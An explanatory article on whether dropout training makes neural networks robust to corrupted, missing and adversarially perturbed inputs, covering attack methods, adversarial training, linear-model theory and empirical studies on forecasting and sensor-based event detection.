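# Does dropout make neural networks more robust to adversarial and corrupted inputs?

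## Dropout, input perturbations and how robustness is measured

Dropout is a technique for training neural networks, which consist of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, applies a simple function to it and passes the result on. Dropout switches off a random selection of units each time the network processes a training example. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced the technique in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* to reduce overfitting, in which a large network fits its training examples almost perfectly but does worse on new ones. They attributed much of the overfitting to co-adaptation, meaning units that are useful only in the presence of particular other units. Because dropout may switch off any of those other units, each unit has to detect something useful on its own.

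On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, the best published result for a plain network was 160 errors. Switching off half the hidden units (those between input and output) and capping the size of the weights reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a random 20% of the pixels reduced it to about 110. But these errors were all on unaltered images. Researchers disagree about whether dropout also keeps a network accurate on noisy, incomplete or deliberately altered inputs, partly because they use "robustness" for different things when they test it.

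### One pass through a dropout layer

Let $y_j$ be the output of unit $j$ and let $q$ be the dropout rate, the probability that a unit is off in a given pass. Dropout replaces $y_j$ with

$$\tilde{y}_j = \frac{r_j \, y_j}{1-q}, \qquad r_j \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1-q),$$

where $r_j$ is 1 with probability $1-q$ and 0 with probability $q$, independently for each unit. One draw of all the $r_j$ together is a mask. Dividing the survivors by $1-q$ makes up for the missing units, so that the average of $\tilde{y}_j$ over many masks is just $y_j$.

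In a small example, four units with outputs 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 feed one unit in the next layer through weights 1, 2, −1 and 0.5. Without dropout, that unit receives 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.2. With a dropout rate of 0.5, the mask might be (1, 0, 0, 1), which removes the second and third outputs and doubles the other two to 1.6 and 2.0. The next unit then receives 1.6 + 1.0 = 2.6. Under the opposite mask, (0, 1, 1, 0), it receives 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. Both values are far from 1.2, but their average is exactly 1.2, as is the average over all sixteen possible masks.

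Each dropout mask leaves a subnetwork, and training computes the weight updates using only that subnetwork. A network with $n$ units contains $2^n$ subnetworks, which all share one set of weights.

(A warning about notation. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, the fuller account of the method, write $p$ for the probability of *keeping* a unit. The documentation page PyTorch's *Dropout*, for a widely used software library, has $p$ as the probability of *dropping* one. So $p = 0.8$ is mild in the one and drastic in the other. Here "dropout rate" always means the probability of dropping.)

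### Why dropout is normally off at test time

Dropout's random masks are normally used only during training. Srivastava and colleagues treat the trained network as a collection of subnetworks whose predictions would ideally be averaged. Running all $2^n$ subnetworks of a network with $n$ units is infeasible, but a single pass through the complete network approximates the average well. They checked this on MNIST by averaging the predictions of randomly sampled subnetworks for each test image, and needed about 50 samples to match the single pass. Keeping the masks at test time would also make the output random, so the same image could get different labels on two runs.

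Dropout originally left the surviving units unscaled during training and scaled the weights down afterwards. Scaling the surviving units up during training, as in the formula above, has the same effect with suitable learning rates and initial weights. PyTorch uses this second method, so its dropout layer passes its input through unchanged at test time.

Several relatives of dropout remove something other than hidden units:

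- Input dropout applies the mask to the input itself, for instance to pixels. Srivastava and colleagues often found a rate of 20% best for inputs, against 50% for hidden units.
- DropConnect removes individual connections between units and leaves the units in place.
- Channel dropout, used in image networks, removes a whole feature map at once, that is, the full grid of outputs that one filter produces as it slides across the image.
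- Stochastic depth skips entire layers at random, so that a skipped layer's input travels on unchanged.

### Noise, missing entries and adversarial perturbations

Random noise, such as static on a photograph or a small random number added to every pixel, changes the input without regard to the network. Blur and fog are loosely similar because they aren't chosen with the network in mind either. Missing pixels or measurements, which are usually read as zero, are a harsher kind of damage. Input dropout produces the same damage during training.

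An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is chosen to make the network err, usually with the help of the network's own gradients. A big enough change can turn any image into any other, so researchers limit its size. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three common ways of measuring that size. The L0 distance is the number of entries changed, though for colour images some authors count pixels and others count each colour channel separately. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single entry.

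These measures can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1 under all three measures. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 is a change of size 784 under L0, 2.8 under L2 and 0.1 under L∞. A network might resist one of these changes and fail badly on the other, so a robustness figure means little without its budget. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the standard L∞ budget is 8/255 (*Auto-ART*, 2026), or about 3% of the range from dark to bright.

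Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a linear model to explain why a tiny chosen change does so much more harm than random noise of the same size. If the model computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and the weights have average size $m$, then an attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. If each input instead moves by $\epsilon$ in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the sum typically shifts by about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. For 784 pixels, the chosen change shifts the sum about 28 times as far as the random one. Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

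They also ran a control relevant to dropout, and found that training on random noise gave almost no protection against adversarial images. A network with no special protection misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial MNIST images. Training with a random $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ added to each pixel lowered this to 86.2%, while training with uniformly distributed noise gave 90.4%.

### How the attacks work

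The simplest attack in general use comes from the same paper. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, computes the gradient of the loss (the number that training tries to make small) with respect to the input, and takes one step that raises it:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the network's weights. The attack moves every pixel up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, the most the L∞ limit allows. This is the worst possible change within that limit for a logistic regression, but for a deep network it is only an estimate based on the slope at one point. Carlini and Wagner stress that the attack was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest harmful change.

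Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the idea in small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one. If a step takes the image outside the budget, PGD moves the image back to the nearest allowed point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from up to 100,000 random starting points around single images, and the final losses were nearly all alike. From this, they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

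The C&W attack, from Carlini and Wagner, turns the problem round. Instead of fixing a budget and looking for an error inside it, the attack looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the network output a chosen wrong class $t$. It minimises

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; 0\Big),$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$. The term $f$ falls to zero once the target class has the top score, and $c$ sets how much the attack cares about that relative to keeping the change small. Carlini and Wagner searched for a good $c$ separately for each image, and in their tests they ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each. Compared with the single step of FGSM, that is a great deal of effort.

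PGD can also be unreliable, because its result depends on the step size and its usual loss can give useless gradients. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore built AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks with no parameters to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries changes and checks the output without using gradients. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 published models. It gave a lower robustness figure than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls it the de facto standard, and RobustBench,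 the main public leaderboard, uses it for L2 and L∞ budgets. L0 budgets need a separate sparse version. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, though people sometimes claim more for it.

### What the attacker knows, and what the scores mean

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks this access and crafts the perturbation on another network, often one trained on similar data. Such perturbations often fool the target network too, but testing with them alone can greatly overestimate its robustness. Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network, for example, kept 64% accuracy under transfer attacks but only 46% under their strongest white-box attacks.

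Two scores recur in this literature. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack causes the intended error. Suppose a network classifies 90% of clean images correctly, and an untargeted attack, where any wrong answer counts as a success, succeeds on 60% of those images. Robust accuracy is then 36% (40% of 90%). This conversion doesn't work for a targeted attack, which succeeds only if the network chooses one particular wrong class, because the network may instead choose a different wrong class. A network can therefore misclassify many of the attacked images even when the targeted attack's success rate is low.

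Both scores can also overstate robustness, because every error an attack finds is real, but the attack may miss others. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that inconsistencies between attack implementations can severely distort the results.

### Adversarial training and gradient masking

The most dependable known defence is to train on attacks. In adversarial training, the procedure generates fresh adversarial examples against the current state of the network and trains on those. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

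$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, solved approximately with PGD, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues had used FGSM, which needs less computation, and trained on a mix of clean and altered images. The error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This is a striking result compared with the failure of random noise, but it measures robustness only to the attack used in training.

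Some defences look robust only because they break the attack. In gradient masking, a network's gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial perturbations still exist. This can happen by accident when a network is almost certain of the right class, because the usual loss is then so flat that its computed gradient rounds to zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model. When they divided all its raw scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, PGD worked and the apparent robustness shrank. Another example is defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. It had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on 100% of images.

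The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence. This matters for dropout because random masks at test time give the attacker a different gradient on every pass, and an attack that ignores the randomness may fail for that reason alone.

### Four claims under one name

"Dropout improves robustness" can mean any of the following:

1. Networks trained with dropout lose less accuracy when inputs are noisy or partly missing. To test this, one damages inputs at random and counts errors. No attacker is involved.
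2. Training-only dropout leaves a network that is harder to fool with worst-case perturbations. The test is a strong white-box attack on the finished, deterministic network. Goodfellow and colleagues deny that dropout brings any significant benefit of this sort.
3. Test-time dropout, with the masks still running when the model is in use, frustrates attackers, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, propose. Here the attack has to take the randomness into account.
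4. Dropout makes adversarial training work better. The comparison is between adversarial training with dropout and adversarial training without it.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for another. A network can classify images with half their pixels missing and still fail under FGSM, because random deletions almost never align with the weights the way an attacker's changes do. If a network is robust with dropout masks active at test time, that robustness may come entirely from the masks and disappear when they are turned off. A gain within adversarial training could arise only because dropout limits overfitting to the adversarial training examples.

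## The view that dropout trains in robustness to missing and corrupted inputs

Tolerance of missing and noisy inputs is the kind of robustness most closely linked to dropout, because input dropout damages the training examples in much the same way. For linear models, researchers can calculate exactly how deleting inputs affects the weights, and can prove that dropout is the best preparation for a certain family of disturbances. For deep networks, the evidence is mostly experimental and less clear.

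van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, give two reasons for damaging training data on purpose. One is overfitting. The other is that the inputs will be damaged in use: a search engine may skip a feature that takes too long to compute, or a robot's sensor may fail. Someone who knows how often this happens can delete features at the same rate in training, and the training data then resemble what the model will meet later. The crude way to do this is to make many damaged copies of each example. As the number of copies goes to infinity, the average loss over them becomes an expected loss, and for some models that has an exact formula that needs no copies at all. Van der Maaten and colleagues report that linear classifiers trained on such formulas coped better with features deleted at test time.

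### Dropout as a penalty on the weights

The formula is easiest to derive for linear regression. Suppose the model predicts $y$ by the weighted sum $\sum_j x_j \beta_j$, and let $\tilde{x}_j$ be the input $x_j$ after dropout at rate $q$, with the usual scaling. Its average is still $x_j$ and the average of its square is $x_j^2/(1-q)$, so its variance is

$$\frac{x_j^2}{1-q} - x_j^2 = \frac{q}{1-q}\, x_j^2.$$

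Dropout deletes each input independently, so the variance of the prediction is the sum of these variances, each multiplied by $\beta_j^2$. For any random prediction, the expected squared error equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\Big(y - \sum_j \tilde{x}_j \beta_j\Big)^2 = \Big(y - \sum_j x_j \beta_j\Big)^2 + \frac{q}{1-q} \sum_j x_j^2 \beta_j^2.$$

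The first term on the right is the ordinary error on the undamaged example. The second penalizes large weights, and its strength depends only on the dropout rate. The factor $q/(1-q)$ is 0.25 at a rate of 0.2, 1 at 0.5 and 4 at 0.8.

Statisticians call a penalty on squared weights a ridge penalty. The ordinary version charges every weight the same price, whereas dropout scales the price by the size of the feature. This makes the units of measurement irrelevant. If someone records a length in centimetres instead of metres, $x_j$ becomes 100 times larger and the weight that does the same job 100 times smaller, so $x_j^2\beta_j^2$ stays the same. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, give the weights that minimise the whole expression over a training set:

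$$\hat\beta = \Big(X^\top X + \frac{q}{1-q}\,\text{diag}(X^\top X)\Big)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where $X$ has one training example in each row and diag keeps only the diagonal of a matrix.

### Ten copies of one signal

It may not be obvious why a penalty on weights should help when inputs go missing. Take ten thermometers in one room, all reading the same temperature, and a model that has to report it. The model could put a weight of 1 on one thermometer and ignore the rest, or a weight of 0.1 on each. If the true value is 1, both models report 1, and ordinary training has no reason to prefer either. Dropout does distinguish them:

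| | Weight 1 on one copy | Weight 0.1 on each copy |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with all inputs present | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared weights | 1 | 0.1 |
| Dropout penalty at rate 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Prediction after losing the worst possible input | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average squared error after losing one input at random | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Error variance if each input has independent noise of variance 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

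The last row extends the result from missing inputs to noisy ones. Independent noise of equal variance adds an error proportional to the sum of squared weights, which is the quantity dropout penalises here. So training with deletions alone also improves the model's performance under this kind of noise.

The word "independent" matters, though. If a heater next to the wall raises all ten readings by 0.2, both models are wrong by 0.2, and spreading the weight gains nothing. (An attacker isn't limited to independent disturbances either, and dropout can help under an L2 budget while hurting under an L∞ one.)

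Dropout also makes the model less accurate on clean data. Minimising the full expected loss at a dropout rate of 0.5 gives each of the ten thermometers a weight of 1/11 instead of 1/10, so the model outputs 0.91 times the true temperature when they all work. With a single thermometer, the best weight is 0.5 and the model outputs half the true temperature. Redundant inputs therefore reduce the error that dropout causes on clean data.

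When the inputs contain no redundancy, dropout can fail to add any robustness. Blanchet and colleagues show that if the inputs are uncorrelated, then with enough data dropout just multiplies every weight by $1-q$. A classifier that only checks whether the weighted sum is above zero therefore makes the same decisions as it would have made without dropout, on both intact and damaged inputs. So even in the linear theory, dropout adds robustness by making the model use redundant information, which the data must already contain.

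### Classification and other losses

Logistic regression and several other standard models belong to the family of generalised linear models, which use the weighted sum $s = \sum_j x_j\beta_j$ to set the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Leaving out constants, the loss on one example has the form

$$\Psi(s) - ys,$$

where $\Psi$ is a convex function, meaning one that curves upward. For logistic regression, $\Psi(s) = \log(1+e^s)$. Dropout preserves the average of $s$, so it leaves the average of $ys$ alone. But random variation in $s$ can only raise the average of a function that curves upward. Expanding $\Psi$ to second order gives the approximate increase:

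$$\frac{1}{2}\,\Psi''(s)\,\frac{q}{1-q} \sum_j x_j^2\beta_j^2.$$

This is the ridge penalty again, with an extra factor for the curvature of $\Psi$ at each example. In logistic regression, that factor is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. It is 0.25 when the model gives even odds and about 0.01 when the model is 99% sure. Most of the penalty therefore comes from examples where the model is undecided, and a weight that matters only where the model is already confident is penalized lightly. Blanchet and colleagues count Wager, Wang and Liang's *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) among the earlier explanations of why dropout reduces overfitting.

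The expansion assumes that dropout changes $s$ only slightly, which is doubtful when the dropout rate is 0.5 and a few weights are large. In a deep network, the comparable penalty also depends on the network's derivatives and is harder to interpret.

### Deletions chosen to do the most harm

Everything so far assumes that inputs disappear at random. Globerson and Roweis (2006) objected to that assumption in *Nightmare at Test Time*, six years before dropout. Their examples are dead pixels in a camera, failing sensors, and spam, where a word like "hurricane" can indicate junk mail one season and stop appearing the next. They argue that a model of random deletion may be wrong because nobody knows in advance which features will disappear. They instead train against the worst deletion of up to $K$ features, chosen separately for each example.

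For a linear classifier, the worst deletion is easy to find. Let the correct label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. Feature $j$ then contributes $y\,w_j x_j$ towards the correct answer, where $w_j$ is its weight and $x_j$ its value, and an adversary who can delete $K$ features removes the $K$ largest contributions. Globerson and Roweis use the hinge loss, which is zero if the remaining contributions sum to at least 1 and otherwise equals the shortfall. Suppose four features contribute 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, for a total of 2.0. Deleting two at random leaves 1.0 on average. The adversary removes 0.9 and 0.6, which leaves 0.5, so the loss is 0.5.

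Their method, FDROP, finds the weights that minimise this worst-case loss plus a ridge penalty. They tested it on artificial data with 20 features, one of which was far more informative than the others, and deleted that feature from a growing share of the test examples. The error of a standard linear support vector machine rose with the share of deletions, while FDROP's error, with $K = 1$, stayed roughly constant.

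Their pictures of MNIST digits show how this differs from dropout. With $K = 50$, the adversary deletes the pixels whose removal makes a "five" look as much as possible like a "three". Deleting 50 of the 784 pixels at random would leave a slightly speckled five.

Van der Maaten and colleagues object that training against worst-case deletion takes too much computation and prepares a model for events that rarely happen. They have a point about computation, since FDROP needs a variable for every feature of every training example, and Globerson and Roweis describe it as feasible for roughly a thousand features and a thousand training examples. Whether the worst case is too pessimistic depends on who or what deletes the features. Random deletion is a good model of sensors that fail independently, but not of spammers who learn which words give them away.

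### Dropout noise as the worst noise in a family

Blanchet and colleagues found a sense in which dropout, for all its randomness, is also a worst case. They describe a game between two players. The "statistician" picks the weights of a generalised linear model and wants a low expected loss. "Nature" damages the inputs and wants a high one. Nature multiplies each input $x_j$ by a random factor $\xi_j$ and may choose the distribution of the factors, under three restrictions:

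- Each factor lies between 0 and $1/(1-q)$.
- Each factor is 1 on average, so the damage doesn't shift the inputs systematically.
- The factors are independent of one another and of the example they damage.

At $q = 0.5$, for instance, nature may multiply each input by any factor between 0 and 2. It could leave the data unchanged by always choosing 1, draw the factor uniformly from the interval, or use ordinary dropout noise, which is 0 or 2 with equal probability.

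The proof that dropout noise raises the expected loss the most starts with the noise factor on a single input. With all the other factors fixed, the loss is a convex function of this one, so between any two points its graph never rises above the straight line joining them. Moving probability from the middle of the interval $[0, 1/(1-q)]$ to its two ends, while keeping the average at 1, therefore cannot lower the expected loss. The worst distribution puts all its probability on the two ends. For the average to be 1, the upper end must have probability $1-q$, which leaves probability $q$ for zero, as in dropout at rate $q$.

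The same argument applies to each remaining input in turn, and replacing its original noise with dropout noise never lowers the loss. In linear regression, the added loss is proportional to the variance of the noise factor. At $q = 0.5$, that variance is 1 for dropout noise and 1/3 for noise spread evenly between 0 and 2.

Dropout noise is nature's most harmful choice whatever weights the statistician picks, so minimising the worst-case loss is the same as minimising the dropout loss. Dropout noise and the weights trained under it are therefore in equilibrium, because each is the best reply to the other. Nature gains nothing by seeing the weights before it chooses the noise.

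This guarantees that corrupting the training data with any noise that meets the three restrictions will not raise the expected loss above the dropout training loss. The guarantee is exact and holds for any sample size.

This view also covers only damaged versions of the training examples, not new examples. Blanchet and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the training data by noise will not, in general, reproduce the distribution the data came from.

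They also use dropout to protect against overconfidence about new, undamaged data, which is different from robustness to corruption. They set the dropout rate to a constant divided by the square root of the number of examples, so quadrupling the data halves the rate. They choose the constant so that the reported training loss is unlikely to understate the true loss. In a simulated regression with ten inputs and 1,000 examples, they aimed for a reported loss above the true loss 90% of the time and got 88%. The figure was 40% for ordinary least squares and 52% for a dropout rate chosen by cross-validation.

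### Hidden layers, and what nature may not do

Blanchet and colleagues partly extend the theorem to a network with one hidden layer. The output of such a network is a weighted sum of its hidden units, so the hidden units act as inputs to the output layer. If nature multiplies the hidden units by noise, the original proof applies and dropout noise is again the worst choice. The same reasoning covers the last hidden layer of a deeper network.

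Noise on the inputs themselves is harder to analyze because it passes through the hidden units before it reaches the loss. The loss may then not be convex in the noise, so the step from the middle of the interval to its ends can fail. Blanchet and colleagues report that they found no general result for this case. They offer a heuristic argument for linear outputs with Gaussian errors. If the factors stay very close to 1, each hidden unit is nearly linear in them, and dropout noise is again the worst case. But factors that close to 1 mean a dropout rate close to zero. The theorem therefore offers some support for the idea that dropout makes deep networks robust to damaged photographs, but doesn't guarantee it.

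The three restrictions also fit photographs poorly. A pixel with the value zero stays zero whatever it is multiplied by, so the family contains no noise that puts grey specks on a black background. Fog brightens neighbouring pixels together, and blur mixes them, so neither affects each pixel independently.

The most important restriction for the rest of the subject is that nature fixes a noise distribution and cannot choose a perturbation for each input after seeing it. Suppose a linear model has 784 inputs, each contributing either $+c$ or $-c$ to the weighted sum, and let $q = 0.5$. Dropout noise changes each contribution by $c$ in a random direction, and the sum typically moves by about $28c$. An attacker who sees the image first can use the same factors, 0 and 2, to delete every positive contribution and double every negative one, which moves the sum by $784c$. This is 28 times as far,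 the same ratio as between chosen and random changes in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues. The theorem does not establish a defence against adversarial perturbations, although the word "adversarial" appears in both settings.

Globerson and Roweis's adversary falls between the two. It looks at each example before acting, but it can only delete features, up to $K$ per example.

### Dropping covariates in forecasting

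The proofs mostly don't cover deep networks, so experiments are needed to show whether deleting inputs during training helps these networks, and whether it also helps with other kinds of damage. Hu and Ai (2026), in *Exogenous Dropout*, tested this on forecasting models that use both the past values of the series they predict and covariates (side information such as weather or demand forecasts). During training, they deleted each covariate with probability 0.3, over its whole time span, and scaled up the remaining ones. They never deleted the history of the target series.

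They trained five models with and without this dropout on electricity prices in five markets, the water level of a Chilean reservoir, and readings from a German weather station with 20 covariates. They used five random seeds for each setting. At test time they left the covariates clean, added noise as large as each covariate's standard deviation, shifted the covariates in time by at least three steps, or set them all to zero. They scored the results by squared error relative to a model that ignores covariates. A score of +30% means the error is 30% higher than that model's, so the covariates do more harm than good.

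On electricity prices, dropout reduced the damage from every kind of corruption in every model. The best model, DAG, went from +32% to +3% under noise, from +25% to −8% under time shifts, and from +24% to −4% with the covariates missing. On clean data it got only slightly worse, going from −27.5% to −26.1%. The other models did less well. Two of them, iTransformer and CrossLinear, improved from about +62% to about +32% under noise, which is still much worse than using no covariates.

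Some of this success is unsurprising, because the models trained with zeroed covariates. The reservoir data have two covariates, precipitation and inflow, so at a dropout rate of 0.3 both are zeroed in 9% of training steps. But with 20 covariates, the chance that all are zeroed at once is about 3 in 100 billion, and dropout still helped. BoundEx, a model that Hu and Ai built, went from +39% to −3.5% on the weather data with everything missing. Noise and time shifts differ even more from the training inputs.

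Hu and Ai designed BoundEx to test the rival explanation that robustness needs a special architecture. BoundEx has a learned gate that can shut out the covariates, leaving the model to rely on the target's own history. But the gate didn't shut. On electricity prices, in the version trained with dropout, its average value fell only from 0.73 on clean data to 0.60 with all covariates missing, where 0 means fully closed. DAG, which has no such gate, was more robust than BoundEx when both were trained with dropout.

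Hu and Ai also varied the dropout rate. The table shows how far DAG's scores were above or below those of the model without covariates, in per cent (lower is better).

| Dropout rate | Prices: clean | Prices: noise | Prices: shifted | Prices: missing | Weather: clean | Weather: noise | Weather: shifted | Weather: missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −27.5 | +32.2 | +24.8 | +23.7 | −43.8 | −10.3 | −19.3 | −14.5 |
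| 0.1 | −27.5 | +17.3 | +7.3 | +8.6 | −42.4 | −11.8 | −17.9 | −14.3 |
| 0.3 | −26.1 | +3.4 | −7.9 | −4.3 | −39.2 | −12.3 | −12.8 | −15.3 |
| 0.5 | −24.2 | −2.8 | −12.6 | −8.8 | −34.8 | −11.3 | −9.2 | −15.1 |
| 0.7 | −21.9 | −6.2 | −13.9 | −10.4 | −31.3 | −8.0 | −5.1 | −13.7 |

On prices, robustness increases with the dropout rate all the way to 0.7, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. Hu and Ai describe the same pattern for the other two domains, but their weather figures don't match it. Under time shifts, DAG gets steadily worse as the rate rises, from −19.3% to −5.1%. Under noise, it barely improves and then worsens again.

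A likely reason is that weather changes slowly, so a covariate shifted by a few ten-minute steps is still quite informative, and a model that has learned to rely less on its covariates makes less use of that information. If so, covariate dropout partly trains the model to rely on the target's own history, the one input that is never deleted, and not only to spread weight over redundant copies as in the thermometer example.

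Dropout failed in other cases too. On the reservoir data, BoundEx was already robust without dropout, and adding it made the model slightly worse under noise (from +2.1% to +3.0%) and time shifts (from −10.1% to −8.2%). When Hu and Ai removed BoundEx's fallback, its reservoir forecasts were bad under every condition, and dropout worsened the missing-covariate score from +67% to +83%. At a dropout rate of 0.7, BoundEx's clean electricity forecasts became worse than those of the model without covariates. On the weather data, dropout worsened iTransformer's score under time shifts from +107% to +138%, but this is weak evidence because the model failed to train properly on two of the five seeds.

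None of these corruptions was adversarial. Hu and Ai leave that for future work.

### Dropping sensors in event detection

In the thermometer example, one penalty covers both missing and noisy inputs. Kurosawa (2026), in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, tested the two separately and found that a network can be robust to one but not the other. The task is to decide whether a short recording from eight channels contains an event. The recordings come from earthquake sensors, an optical fibre in a borehole, and industrial machines. In training, each channel had a 20% chance of being zeroed, with at least one always kept.

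Kurosawa built CEPHALON, a large detector with many redundant parts, and compared it with three standard designs: a plain convolutional network, a temporal convolutional network and a small transformer. All four were trained with sensor dropout, but only CEPHALON was also trained without it.

The scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random recording with an event above a random one without, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the noise tests, the noise is as powerful as the signal at 0 dB and about three times as powerful at −5 dB.

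| Detector | Sensor dropout in training | Four of eight sensors lost | Noise at 0 dB | Noise at −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEPHALON | yes | 0.982 | 0.970 | 0.899 |
| CEPHALON | no | 0.741 | 0.808 | 0.603 |
| Plain convolutional | yes | 0.986 | about 0.93 | 0.512 |
| Temporal convolutional | yes | 0.993 | about 0.82 | 0.502 |
| Small transformer | yes | 0.899 | about 0.89 | 0.698 |

The clearest evidence here comes from CEPHALON's two rows, which compare the same architecture trained with and without sensor dropout. Both versions score 1.000 on clean recordings, but the one trained with dropout does far better when sensors fail. It also does far better under noise, although training with deletions did not expose it to noise. When Kurosawa switched off most of CEPHALON's redundant parts instead, the score at −5 dB fell only from 0.899 to 0.853. With seven of the eight sensors gone, however,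 dropout raised the score only from 0.543 to 0.586.

The two convolutional detectors had the same sensor dropout as CEPHALON and tolerated the loss of four sensors, but they performed at chance at −5 dB. Kurosawa calls sensor dropout the dominant cause of robustness to noise, which is a fair reading of the results within CEPHALON. It can't be the whole explanation across architectures, because it did not make the convolutional detectors robust to noise. Kurosawa allows for this and suggests that dropout interacts with CEPHALON's more expressive early layers.

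These results also don't fit the linear account very well. A detector that survives the loss of half its sensors evidently doesn't rely on any one of them, and in the thermometer example that would have been enough to reduce the effect of independent noise too. One possible explanation is that a nonlinear network can learn to ignore a dead channel, which is easy to recognise because it is exactly zero throughout. When all eight channels are very noisy, the network has no clean channel to use instead.

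The study can't settle this, because the three standard detectors have no version trained without dropout. They might have collapsed even sooner without it, or dropout might not have helped them under noise. For the same reason, the study can't settle whether sensor dropout explains how well they survive lost sensors. Kurosawa's repetitions also varied only the test noise, so they don't show how much retraining the detectors would change the scores.

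## The view that dropout does not protect against worst-case perturbations

Sceptics can accept that dropout helps when sensors fail but deny that it helps against an attacker. Their view concerns networks that use dropout only in training and face an attacker who can compute their gradients. In the best-known version of this view, Goodfellow and colleagues claim that generic methods against overfitting, including dropout, do not make a network significantly less vulnerable to adversarial examples, because overfitting isn't what makes it vulnerable.

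### Overfitting as the first suspect

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image, measured by L2 norm, that would make a network assign it to a chosen wrong class. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied, including AlexNet, an image classifier trained with dropout.

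Researchers first suspected that deep networks were vulnerable to worst-case perturbations because they were too nonlinear, with too little regularisation (pressure not to fit the training examples too closely) and too little averaging over different models. If so, dropout should be a good remedy, since it is a regulariser and also approximates an average over many subnetworks.

One of Szegedy and colleagues' results counts against the idea that adversarial examples come from overfitting alone. They split the MNIST training set in two and found that many adversarial images made for a network trained on one half also fooled a network trained on the other. If the networks had merely overfitted, they should have learned different accidental patterns, because their training data differed.

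They also regularised a simple linear classifier with weight decay, a penalty on squared weights. This made the classifier harder to fool but much less accurate. Going from a very weak penalty to an extreme one raised the average change needed to fool it from 0.062 to 0.14 per pixel (as a root mean square), but also raised the error on clean test images from 7.4% to 20%.

### The linear explanation

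Goodfellow and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite explanation, that networks are too linear. In a linear model, many tiny changes add up if each one follows the sign of its weight, and the total grows with the number of inputs. This requires neither overfitting nor nonlinearity. Their logistic regression for distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s, which has only one weight per pixel, misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images perturbed by FGSM with a budget of 0.25.

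Designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, although the networks as a whole are not linear. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive inputs on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest. Both are linear except at the points where they switch from one linear function to another.

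Goodfellow and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that this matters. As they moved an image farther along the FGSM direction, a maxout network's raw class scores changed almost linearly, and its wrong answers persisted over a wide range of perturbation sizes. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions rather than rare pockets.

For their other piece of evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues compared the mistakes different models made on adversarial images created for a maxout network. When the maxout network and a simple linear classifier both got an image wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point and so behave very unlike linear units, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues concede that linearity does not explain every shared mistake.

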